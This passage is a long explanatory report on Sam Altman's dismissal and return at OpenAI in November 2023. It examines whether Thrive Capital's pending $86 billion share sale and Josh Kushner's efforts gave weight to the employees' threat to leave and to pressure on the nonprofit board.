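# Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner and the return of Sam Altman to OpenAI in November 2023

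## OpenAI's structure, Thrive's investment and the five days of the crisis

OpenAI is the San Francisco organisation that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and late the following Tuesday it agreed to take him back. At the time Thrive Capital, a New York investment firm that Josh Kushner founded and runs, was a few weeks from completing a purchase of shares from OpenAI's employees that valued the business at about $86 billion. Nearly all of those employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and several investors also wanted him back. Participants and commentators still disagree about how much the share sale strengthened the employees' threat, and about how hard Kushner and other investors pushed. The disagreement matters because OpenAI's structure was meant to prevent investors from controlling such decisions.

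### A business under a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit can take donations but has no shares to sell, and by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but would limit their returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

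The nonprofit also kept control through a chain of companies, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., and its board were at the top. It wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to run the capped-profit business, OpenAI Global, LLC. A holding company owned most of that business, and Microsoft had a minority interest. The nonprofit, employees and investors had interests in the holding company. Investors in the business therefore got a claim on its capped profits, but the right to manage it stayed with a company that only the nonprofit owned.

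In June 2023 OpenAI's website described the business as "fully controlled by the OpenAI Nonprofit". A letter to two state attorneys general from Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign that wanted tighter safeguards when OpenAI later set out to change its structure, quotes this description. The campaign had a reason to stress the nonprofit's power, but the description was OpenAI's own.

Investors also had fair warning that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. The paperwork that they and the employees signed began with large purple boxes, and it put the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organisation's principles, first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The operating agreement, the contract that governs the capped-profit company, advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". It also put the mission, to ensure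 that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

This was far from normal practice. The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture investors in an ordinary start-up buy preferred shares, which carry special rights, and ask for seats on the board. Together they often hold most of the votes, and through the board they can hire and fire the senior managers. At OpenAI, the power to fire Altman belonged to the board of the nonprofit, which had no shareholders to vote its directors in or out. Microsoft was by far the largest investor but had no position on the board before the crisis, according to TIME. Confino (2023) wrote in Fortune during the crisis that Microsoft had spent billions and still could not tell OpenAI what to do. The board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had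 achieved artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), and at that point Microsoft's licences would no longer cover the new technology.

Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only those without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The independent directors held no equity, so they would not gain money if OpenAI's valuation rose or lose any if a share sale collapsed.

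In 2019 the board included Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors in the capped-profit company. He left in March 2023 because of potential conflicts with his investments. By November the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The three outsiders were half the board, so they needed Sutskever's support to outvote Altman and Brockman.

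OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a duty to pursue a stated mission.

### Kushner and Thrive

Kushner was 38 during the crisis. He is the younger brother of Jared Kushner, Donald Trump's son-in-law and former adviser, and he owned almost all of Thrive. The firm's first fund, in 2010, was $5 million; its eighth was $3.3 billion. Thrive makes a few large investments. It invested in Instagram shortly before Facebook bought it, built up a stake of about a tenth in the software platform GitHub before Microsoft bought it, and put $1.8 billion into the payments company Stripe in 2023.

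Most of the detail about Thrive and OpenAI comes from two long magazine profiles. Fortune published *The rise of Joshua Kushner* (Shontell, 2023) less than two weeks after Altman's return, and Colossus later published *The New World* (Stern, 2025). Both writers had unusual access to Kushner and his colleagues, so they were well placed to learn what Thrive had paid, but they heard the story largely from people who admired him or worked for him.

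According to Shontell, Kushner and Altman had known each other since about 2011. During a walk at a conference in Arizona in March 2022, Altman listed the reasons to doubt OpenAI as an investment, including Microsoft's large stake and complicated partnership. Kushner said he wanted to invest anyway. Stern adds that colleagues heard Kushner argue that if OpenAI could create enough value, everything else was solvable, including the nonprofit structure. So Thrive invested knowing that it would have no formal say.

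### How a tender offer works

Employees of a private company often hold shares that are worth a great deal on paper and that they cannot sell on any stock exchange. A tender offer gives them a way to turn some of those shares into cash. (At OpenAI the "shares" were capped claims on profit, but everyone involved used the ordinary word.)

The company and a lead buyer first agree on a price per share. The headline valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, although only a small fraction of the company changes hands. The lead buyer says how much it will take, and other investors commit to the rest. The company then tells eligible holders what they may sell and by what date, and each decides whether to take part. If holders offer more shares than the buyers want, everyone's sale is usually scaled back. The sellers receive their money and the buyers receive their shares only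 at the closing. Until then, an employee who has agreed to sell is likely to be paid but has not yet received any cash.

None of the money goes to the company, but the tender helps it compete for staff against rivals that can offer engineers publicly traded stock, which they can sell at once. The buyer gets a larger stake, though on weaker terms than in a normal funding round. Shontell notes that buyers in a tender are low in the order of payment if the start-up collapses.

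The price had risen quickly. The technology news site The Information, citing a person with direct knowledge of the deal, reported that employees had sold shares to Thrive and others around April 2023 at a valuation of $27 billion. At $86 billion, a holding worth $1 million in April would fetch about $3.2 million, assuming no new shares had been issued in between.

### What Thrive had at stake

The published figures do not line up.

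| Source | Transaction | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | Thrive's term sheet, spring 2022 | $130 million | $29 billion |
| Shontell | Round led by Thrive, early 2023 | Nearly $130 million from Thrive | $29 billion |
| Stern | Tender offer, agreed August 2023 | $400 million from Thrive, out of $500 million | About $90 billion |
| Shontell | Tender offer, agreed October 2023 | — | $86 billion |
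| The Information | Tender offer, as of late November 2023 | Up to $1 billion or more, from all buyers | $86 billion |

The accounts of the first investment may differ only in timing. Thrive could have submitted a term sheet, which outlines a deal, in 2022 and paid in early 2023. However, Stern's profile is not quite consistent with itself, because an earlier passage describes Thrive writing OpenAI a cheque for $150 million.

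The size of the tender is less certain. Stern's $500 million is for employees' shares, while The Information's figure, from a person familiar with the matter, also includes shares that other investors might sell. The offer may also have grown between August and November. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had also committed about $100 million to the tender before Altman's dismissal.

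Stern writes that Thrive had committed around $700 million by 17 November, but the two sums he itemises come to $530 million. Thrive's purchase of employee shares around April, which Stern does not mention, might account for some of the remaining $170 million or so.

The word "committed" matters because the tender had not closed. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that it was in its final stages and that a person familiar with it expected completion as soon as the next month. If the $700 million includes the $400 million for the tender, Thrive had already paid about $300 million, which it could lose if OpenAI collapsed. It still held the other $400 million, or at least that money had not yet reached the employees.

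At a valuation of $86 billion, $400 million would buy less than half of one per cent of OpenAI, and under OpenAI's structure even a much larger holding would have carried no vote on who ran the company.

### From the dismissal to the return

- Friday 17 November. The board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. It meant to keep him on the staff, but he resigned the same day. Microsoft heard the news about a minute before the public did.
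- Saturday 18 November. Unnamed sources told reporters that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back.
- Sunday 19 November. The board instead appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, formerly head of the video-streaming service Twitch, in Murati's place.
- Monday 20 November. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter threatening to leave. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the board's actions.
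- Tuesday 21 November. Shortly after ten at night in California, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. It was already Wednesday on the East Coast, which is why many accounts, Fortune (2023) among them, date the return to 22 November.

The agreement made Altman chief executive again but gave neither him nor Brockman a seat on the board. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

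Altman and Taylor set out further terms in messages to staff on 29 November. Microsoft would send a non-voting observer to board meetings, and a committee of the board would oversee an independent review of what had happened. The committee, made up of Taylor and Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

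Thrive got no board seat, but on 30 November two people familiar with the matter told CNBC (2023) that its tender offer was still on track at the same valuation of about $86 billion.

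## Did the pending share sale give weight to the employees' demand?

Stern thinks it did. In his profile of Kushner, he argues that the tender offer was Thrive's main source of leverage, because employees had "waited years for liquidity" (the chance to sell their shares for cash) and might revolt if the board's action cost them the sale. This is his own inference, made almost two years later, and nobody involved told him so on the record. People at OpenAI and Thrive were reluctant to discuss the episode in depth, Kushner refused to go into specifics, and Stern writes that he relied mainly on public sources.

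Four things have to be true for it to hold:

1. The sale was large and had not closed.
2. It was in danger as long as Altman was out.
3. Employees knew this, and it affected whether they signed the letter.
4. Their threat to leave changed the board's decision.

### The size and timing of the sale

There is good evidence that a large share sale was unfinished. Estimates of its size run from $500 million to $1 billion or more. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023), a news analysis published on the Monday of the crisis, reported that the tender was due to end at the beginning of December and that the money had not been wired.

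Stern's remark about waiting years needs a qualification, because some employees had sold shares only months before, in an earlier tender that Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. The autumn sale differed in its much higher price.

### How the sale fared while Altman was out

On Saturday 18 November, the day after the dismissal, The Information reported that the sale was in doubt. Three former employees who had planned to take part no longer expected it to happen, or thought it would go ahead only at a lower price. Brockman and three senior researchers had also resigned by then, so the former employees were not reacting to Altman's dismissal alone. That night The Information added in an update that the sale "appeared safe" because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

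The board appointed Shear instead. On Monday Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. She did not name a source, and this may have been her own reading. After Altman's reinstatement, a person familiar with the matter told The Information that the sale was back on track and should close in December.

So the reported prospects of the sale rose and fell with the prospects of Altman's return. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and the former employees were guessing. But a separate market for OpenAI's private shares moved in the same direction. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, sellers had been offering blocks of shares at valuations above $100 billion the week before, but the market dried up on the Friday, with hundreds of millions of dollars of deals still pending. Buyers other than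 Thrive also seem to have hesitated to pay the old price for OpenAI without Altman.

The tender then resumed at its old price, and one person told CNBC that it now ran until 5 January 2024. HRKatha (2023), a human-resources news site, said the extension gave employees an extra month to decide whether to sell. CNBC also reported that Altman's removal had jeopardized the sale and that his return allowed it to proceed.

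This is good evidence that the sale was in danger, but weaker evidence that the buyers cared about Altman himself, because his return also ended the threat of mass resignation. Buyers with no attachment to Altman would have hesitated and come back at the same moments if they just didn't want to buy shares at an $86 billion valuation in a company about to lose its engineers.

### Did Thrive make Altman's return a condition?

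On 20 November, the South China Morning Post published the clearest report that week of a link between Thrive's money and Altman's return. It cited one anonymous person with knowledge of the matter, who said that Thrive was pressing ahead with its plans, "assuming it can lure Altman back to OpenAI", and that the plans could be in jeopardy if he stayed away. Thrive declined to comment. Someone at Thrive, OpenAI or another investor could have known this, and anyone who wanted Altman back had a reason to let the staff hear that the money was still available.

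Thrive could have assumed that Altman would return without making his return a condition of the purchase. If it told OpenAI or its employees that it would pay only if he returned, it was deliberately using the money to influence the board's decision. But a buyer can pull out without making such a demand. Purchase agreements often let the buyer withdraw before closing if the business has suffered serious harm, and a buyer who has not signed a binding agreement can withdraw at any time. With the chief executive and the president gone and most of the staff threatening to follow, Thrive would have had ordinary commercial reasons to withdraw or ask for a lower price, whoever it wanted to run the company.

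An employee with shares to sell had little reason to care about the difference, because in both cases the sale would probably fail without Altman. The difference matters a great deal for judging Thrive's conduct, but the report of 20 November fits both readings. The tender agreement or Thrive's messages to OpenAI's management and staff during those five days might settle the question.

### What an employee stood to lose

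If OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had shared the proceeds equally, a $500 million tender would have paid each about $650,000, and a $1 billion tender about $1.3 million. These averages show the rough scale but are a poor guide to what any one employee expected.

Other investors and former employees might sell shares alongside current employees, although OpenAI had made it harder for former employees to do so. Earlier offers had drawn criticism for penalising former employees who had joined competitors (Fortune, 2024). In a later extension of the $86 billion tender, OpenAI let some former staff sell, according to a report by The Information relayed by TheFly.

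Employees' holdings also differed widely. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, a summary of a Business Insider report from December 2023, gives the usual equity package as $2 million over four years, with some employees getting much more. Because staff earn such packages gradually, someone who had joined in the summer of 2023 might have had almost nothing to sell, while an early employee could have held shares worth many millions.

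If an employee's shares were worth $1 million at the tender's $86 billion valuation, they would be worth about $337,000 ($1 million × 29/86) at $29 billion, the valuation at which Thrive first invested. The lower figure only illustrates a large fall, and nobody is known to have offered that price in November 2023.

| Outcome | Cash from the tender | Value of any remaining shares |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the employee stays | $1 million, if the buyers take all the shares | None left |
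| Altman does not return and the employee stays | None, if the buyers withdraw | About $337,000 on paper at a $29 billion valuation, and less if many colleagues leave |
| Altman does not return and the employee joins Microsoft | None, if the buyers withdraw | Possibly nothing, unless Microsoft makes up the loss |

Employees clearly did best if Altman returned. It is less obvious that the sale also made their threat to leave more believable. If they thought Thrive would buy their shares even under a new chief executive, the sale gave them a reason to stay until they were paid. The sale could therefore strengthen the threat only if employees believed it depended on Altman, because then leaving would cost them little more than staying without him.

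Each new signature also gave the next person a stronger reason to sign, because the more colleagues seemed ready to leave, the less the shares of those who stayed would be worth.

### Why nearly everyone signed

The employees told the board that its actions had "made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that they could not work for "people that lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", according to the text in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. They demanded that every director resign and that Altman return. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to" resign and follow him to Microsoft, wording that did not commit anyone to leaving.

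Employees signed quickly. Shontell counted more than 500 signatures by late morning on the East Coast. The South China Morning Post reported more than 700 out of roughly 770 employees, and a later count reached 745, or about 97% of the staff.

The letter based its demand on the board's conduct and gave no financial reason. This is weak evidence about motives, since an appeal to the mission would read better than an appeal to the staff's own payouts. Employees with shares to sell presumably knew that the tender had not closed, and The Information's report that the sale was in jeopardy had been public since Saturday. The two Monday articles that tied the sale to Altman's return came too late to explain most of the signatures. More than 500 people had signed when Shontell published her article, and more than 700 when the South China Morning Post published its own. Staff may have heard about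 the connection privately over the weekend.

Some employees connected their support for Altman with money. Sohail reports that one told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars and equity were at stake. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which draws on the same interviews, points to the $86 billion valuation and the chance it gave staff to sell some of their stock. This is the most direct evidence that money affected the signers, but it comes from a few anonymous people who may not have been typical of the other 700 or so.

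Business Insider reported that a group of longtime employees, who had more influence and more money at stake than most of their colleagues, drafted the letter. Shontell understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped, though she named neither the firm nor her source. Both accounts may be right. Either way, the letter's organisers had more to lose financially than the typical signatory.

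The accounts that give motives other than money come from named people who testified under oath in May 2026. They were witnesses at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. According to a trial report that SarkariForms republished, Rosie Campbell, a witness for Musk who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said she had signed only because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less committed to safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

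Sutskever gave a similar explanation, testifying that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). He had earlier accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a memo to the board, so his signature is hardly evidence of confidence in Altman. Witnesses are unlikely to volunteer a financial motive, and saving the company would also have saved the value of its shares. Still, Campbell gave a specific reason that was unrelated to the tender.

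Loyalty to Altman probably motivated many other employees. Before the letter came out, employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media, and Altman replied to several with hearts. He and Brockman may also have been campaigning in private. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports McCauley's testimony that others had told her and other directors that the two men were phoning employees and saying there had been "an evil coup". She had not heard any such calls herself.

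The board did little to win the employees' support. It gave no examples in its public explanation, and the letter's signers complained that they still did not know why Altman had been dismissed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), describes how the board came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. An unexplained dismissal just before a holiday week would have angered staff even without a pending share sale.

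Finally, some people signed because their colleagues had, and Sohail reports that several felt pressure to sign. Once most employees had signed, a missing name would have been easy to notice, and anyone who held out might have been working for Altman again within days.

### Microsoft's job offer

The threat in the employees' letter depended on their having somewhere to go. They wrote that Microsoft "has assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) treats this offer as very important, according to a reader's summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, because it gave employees an exit and deprived the board of its main means of control. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had also publicly offered to hire any OpenAI researcher who resigned, matching their full pay and equity.

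It was much less clear that Microsoft would replace the money employees expected from the tender. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, predicted that Microsoft would give OpenAI's key people Microsoft stock to replace their lost holdings, in packages of more than $10 million for those who had been there for several years. But according to Sohail's summary of Business Insider's account, Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match employees' pay, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for lost equity.

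Staff later disagreed about whether they would have gone to Microsoft. A former employee told Business Insider that the plan was a bluff. Another thought that people would have carried out the threat and then left Microsoft for other AI start-ups at the first opportunity. The disagreement mattered less from the board's position, because OpenAI would have lost anyone who resigned, wherever they went. Researchers whom several wealthy companies wanted to hire could also credibly threaten to resign with or without a share sale.

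### The effect on the board

The order of events suggests that the letter mattered. The directors had resisted investors and executives over the weekend but gave way the day after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. CNBC partly credited the employees' threat for the change of directors.

The clearest effect was on Sutskever, one of the four remaining directors, who signed the employees' letter himself. The three independent directors owned no shares, so Thrive's money could pressure them only indirectly, by making employees more determined to leave.

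### Would employees have signed with no sale pending?

Most of the employees would probably have signed even without the pending share sale. They had several other reasons to sign, and even their financial reason did not depend entirely on the sale, since the collapse of OpenAI would have wiped out the value of their shares anyway. If 97% of the staff signed, the signers must also have included nearly all of the recent hires, who had little or nothing to sell.

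The pending sale more plausibly affected how urgently people acted and who took the lead. It was due to close within weeks, so employees could lose money they were about to receive rather than a possible future fortune. The sale mattered most to longtime staff, who, according to Business Insider, drafted the letter.

Comparing signers with non-signers would add little, because only about 25 people did not sign. The order in which people signed would be more useful, if a record of it survives. If the tender was a strong motive, the employees with the most to sell should have signed first. But they had also, on the whole, worked with Altman longest, so we would expect the same order if people signed out of loyalty. A fairer test would compare colleagues of similar seniority, some of whom could sell in the tender and some of whom could not. Messages that employees sent each other between Friday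 and Monday would be better still, since they would show whether people discussed the sale before signing.

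## How Kushner and other investors pressed for Altman's return

The tender could sway the three independent directors only through the employees. Kushner also acted personally during the crisis, but accounts of what he did don't distinguish between supporting Altman and his executives, helping to organise the staff, and pressing the board. There is good evidence that he gave personal support, but much less that he pressed the directors. Whether he pressed them matters most for judging how an investor treated a board that was meant to be independent of investors.

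### Support for Altman and his executives

The earliest account comes from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who told Shontell that he phoned Kushner within an hour of hearing about the dismissal, while Murati dealt with Microsoft. Lightcap said Kushner asked how Lightcap and the company were and what he could do to help. Lightcap had expected him to panic and demand a full explanation. The two men spoke around the clock for the next five days, and Lightcap came to check his own thinking with Kushner.

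Lightcap is a good witness to those calls, since he took part in them and his account appeared less than two weeks after the crisis. He also had reasons to speak generously of Kushner, because Thrive was about to buy his colleagues' shares and he was talking to a journalist who was profiling Kushner. He described Kushner's manner but not his advice. If Lightcap repeated any of that advice to the directors, even a friendly call could have added to the pressure on them.

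Five days after Shontell's profile appeared, Beltran (2023) wrote in *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital* that investors, "specifically Thrive Capital", had played an "important role". She relied on Shontell's account of Lightcap's story, so her article does not independently confirm it.

Almost two years later, Altman told Stern that Kushner "put his entire life on hold", did not leave his hotel room for 72 hours and worked "very strategically, very effectively, to get things back on the rails". Stern adds that Kushner kept a video call with his partners open for five days, starting on the only Shabbat anyone at Thrive could remember him working. The word "strategically" suggests that Kushner did more than offer comfort, but Altman gave no example of the strategy.

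### Advice to the executives who rallied the staff

The best evidence that Kushner helped to organise the employees comes from a November 2024 Financial Times article, which Today in the Markets reposted as *Thrive Capital*. Multiple people with knowledge of the situation told the newspaper that Kushner was "instrumental" in Altman's return. The newspaper also reported that he regularly advised OpenAI's remaining senior staff as they tried to understand what had happened and then began to gather employees behind Altman.

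So Kushner was advising the organisers, but that doesn't show that he proposed the employee letter, helped write it or spoke to any of the signers. Shontell reported during the crisis that a venture capital firm had helped with the letter. That firm could have been Thrive or one of several others.

It is also hard to tell how independent the Financial Times's sources were. Its reporters interviewed half a dozen Thrive partners, founders whom Thrive had backed, and institutions that invest through the firm. If the "multiple people" came from those groups, they may all have been repeating Thrive's own view of its importance. Thrive lists the article among press coverage on its website, so the firm presumably has no strong objection to it.

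### Stern's account of pressure on the board

Stern makes the strongest claims, writing that Thrive "reportedly" put relentless pressure on the directors. He says "it seems" that the firm worked through contacts at Microsoft, pushed other investors to join in, influenced press coverage and prepared class-action lawsuits to stop the board from acting. He also writes that the media campaign for Altman "might have been greased in part by Thrive".

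Stern's use of "reportedly", "it seems" and "might have been" shows that he is inferring. He relied chiefly on public sources for this episode, so his profile can't independently confirm that week's news reports. He interviewed Kushner and his partners at length, and they may have told him that his account was broadly right, but he doesn't say so, and Kushner refused to discuss specifics.

There are other reasons to be cautious about Stern's account. He calls the dismissal a "coup", although the directors had formal control, and he describes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chief technology officer. Patrick O'Shaughnessy, whose team publishes Colossus, also runs an investment firm, Positive Sum. In *Josh Kushner* (2026), an episode of his podcast Invest Like the Best, he told Kushner that he had got to know him well. Thrive has invested in Ramp, a financial technology company that sponsors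 the podcast. None of this makes Stern's claims false, but his publisher was friendly to Kushner. The story could also appeal to founders choosing a backer, even if some investors might be embarrassed to have pressed a charity's board.

Kushner's own remarks don't settle much. He told Stern that when he learned of the dismissal, "we just immediately went to war". In an earlier video clip, Fortune's *John Kushner bet $1.3 billion on OpenAI* (2024), whose title gets his first name wrong, he said Thrive had been able to play "a small part, as others were". He could have meant both, since a firm can work furiously and still make only a small difference. "War" suggests he was fighting someone, but he didn't say whom or how.

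On O'Shaughnessy's podcast, Kushner compared OpenAI to the bearer of the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. He said Altman and Brockman had the ring and "everyone is willing to do whatever they can to take it". He added that many people had not acted appropriately. Business Insider's *Josh Kushner uses 'Lord of the Rings'* took this as a comment on the events of November 2023. Kushner did not say whom he meant, and Thrive declined to comment further.

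### Was Thrive the only investor who wanted Altman back?

Reports from the time contradict much of Stern's account of the investors' positions. He calls Thrive "the only significant outside money in the company incentivized for Altman to return", and says that Microsoft favoured a rival laboratory led by Altman while the other investors waited to see what happened.

Microsoft comes closest to fitting his description. It had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, but by hiring Altman and Brockman it could keep the people it most wanted even if OpenAI collapsed. *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) reports that Microsoft's shares rose nearly 2% on the Monday to a record close. The article also quotes Shontell's warning that Microsoft would have to build a new research organisation and might lose part of its investment, so Microsoft still had a reason to prefer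 Altman at OpenAI.

Microsoft's executives also worked to bring Altman back. An exhibit from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit shows Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and two colleagues discussing candidates for a new OpenAI board with Altman by text message in November 2023. GeekWire reports that the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud. Nadella also texted Murati from the Friday to the Tuesday. If Kushner did use contacts at Microsoft, he was approaching a company that was already talking directly to Altman and OpenAI's management.

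Beltran names the venture capital firms Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive as the likely losers, with hundreds of millions of dollars invested between them. They might have been willing to fund a new company under Altman and Brockman. Farnam Street, which publishes a podcast, describes Brockman's account of designing a backup company, "Phoenix", at Altman's house the morning after the dismissal. Once Microsoft announced that it was hiring the two men, a new company seemed unlikely. The venture firms then had a strong reason to want Altman back at OpenAI, because they would own no share of his work at Microsoft.

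Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, adds Tiger Global and Andreessen Horowitz to the firms whose money was in doubt. Most of the firms on her list had bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April. She reported on the Monday that OpenAI's venture investors were "still fighting" for Altman's reinstatement, but she did not say which ones. There is thus good evidence that Sequoia and Tiger Global had a motive to press for his return, but little evidence of what they did. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, attacked the board in an opinion article for The Information.

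The investors' effort began well before Monday. Fortune (2023) wrote of "a pressure campaign from angry OpenAI investors" on the Saturday evening, and *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) described it as continuing on Sunday.

Stern's claim is therefore wrong as he states it. A narrower claim, that Thrive had more money at stake than any other venture firm, could be right. The roughly $700 million Stern says it had committed is more than twice the whole April tender. His claim is also hard to reconcile with his own suggestion that Thrive leaned on other investors, who would have been hard to recruit if they had nothing to gain.

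### The threatened lawsuits

Independent reporting supports the claim that investors considered going to court, but not the claim that Thrive was involved. Tong, Hu and Godoy reported for Reuters on the Monday, in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, that some investors were working with legal advisers to study their options, but did not name the investors. One of Mathews's two sources believed that several firms would contribute to a case, but it was unclear what they would allege.

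The investors' most natural claim would have been that the directors had breached their legal duties, which include taking proper care and not enriching themselves, by damaging the company without good reason. But directors of a nonprofit owe those duties to the nonprofit. Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told Reuters that nobody was quite "in the seat of an injured investor", and that the employees therefore had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists did.

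Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska saw two further obstacles to a lawsuit. OpenAI ran its business through a limited liability company, whose owners can narrow the managers' duties by contract, and this could have shielded the directors. The law also gives people who run organisations wide freedom to make decisions, including bad ones. "You can fire visionary founders," he said, and he thought investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue.

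Investors suing for breach of contract would have had to contend with the warnings in the paperwork they had signed. To "block the board from acting", as Stern puts it, they would also have needed an emergency court order, and a judge would have wanted a claim with a fair chance of success.

Even a weak lawsuit could have frightened the directors, because it could have meant months of work and questioning under oath, and the investors had far more money to spend on lawyers. The threat might have influenced the board, but the board reached its agreement with Altman the day after the Reuters report, before anyone had tested the investors' claims in court.

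### The directors' side

According to Stern, Thrive looked into the board's charge that Altman had not been consistently candid and concluded that it was baseless. He does not say whom Thrive asked, or whether it spoke to the directors.

Former board members testified in 2026 that they removed Altman for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner traced the decision to concerns that Sutskever had brought to her, Fortune reports. Sutskever then set out the evidence in a 52-page memo for the independent directors, with screenshots that came mostly from Murati. He kept the memo from Altman because he believed that Altman would otherwise "find a way to make them [the discussions about removing him] disappear".

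In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever admitted several weaknesses in the evidence against Altman. He had passed on claims from Murati without checking them with the other people involved, and he said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. His testimony supports Thrive's complaint, as Stern reports it, that the directors had no plan for the day after the firing, but it does not support the claim that their accusations had no basis.

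Thrive's other grievance concerned Anthropic, a rival AI company that former OpenAI employees founded. Stern writes that Thrive learned the board was trying to sell OpenAI to Anthropic, in what looked like an attempt by hardline effective altruists to capture the leading AI company. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters worry about dangers from AI.)

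OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger, and Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about it, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called "practical obstacles". He recalled that Toner had suggested the merger and that the other directors supported it much more than he did.

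Toner publicly denied this. Marketing AI Institute quotes her as saying that she had not arranged the board's call with Anthropic and that she disagreed with Sutskever's memory of the other directors as supportive. Toner and Sutskever were both there and have reputations to protect, so their disagreement is hard to resolve without notes from the call. They agree that the board spoke to Anthropic, but Stern's account of a planned sale for ideological reasons goes well beyond that.

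### Why the directors gave way

The board held out against investors over the weekend and gave way only after employees threatened to leave. Despite this, the directors were still refusing at the end of Monday, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The employees' threat may have made investor pressure more effective.

Sutskever's change of sides on Monday was probably important too. In Farnam Street's summary of Brockman's account, Sutskever's public message "changed everything". The other directors still outnumbered him three to one, but they had lost their only ally inside the company. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and had written the case against Altman.

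In his deposition, Sutskever also recalled a meeting after the dismissal at which OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend.

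Kushner could have influenced this argument indirectly through Lightcap, a member of the executive team who was talking to him day and night. But the executives did not need an investor to tell them that a mass resignation would ruin OpenAI, and Sutskever did not mention any investor.

Toner and McCauley's testimony, as Fortune and Bloomberg Government report it, covers why they dismissed Altman but not why they later gave way. Neither Thrive nor Kushner appears in those reports or in Sutskever's answers about the board. A catalogue of trial exhibits on the data-sharing site Hugging Face includes the employee letter, Murati's texts with Nadella and Toner's message introducing Shear to staff. Its summaries of 27 defence exhibits do not mention Thrive or Kushner either.

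This silence is slight evidence that Thrive did not press the directors openly. Musk's lawyers spent much time on Altman's removal, and proof that investors had forced a charity's board to back down would have helped their case. But phone calls leave little written evidence, and if Thrive worked through Microsoft, the press or OpenAI's executives, the directors might have felt the pressure without knowing its source.

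### Loyalty and money

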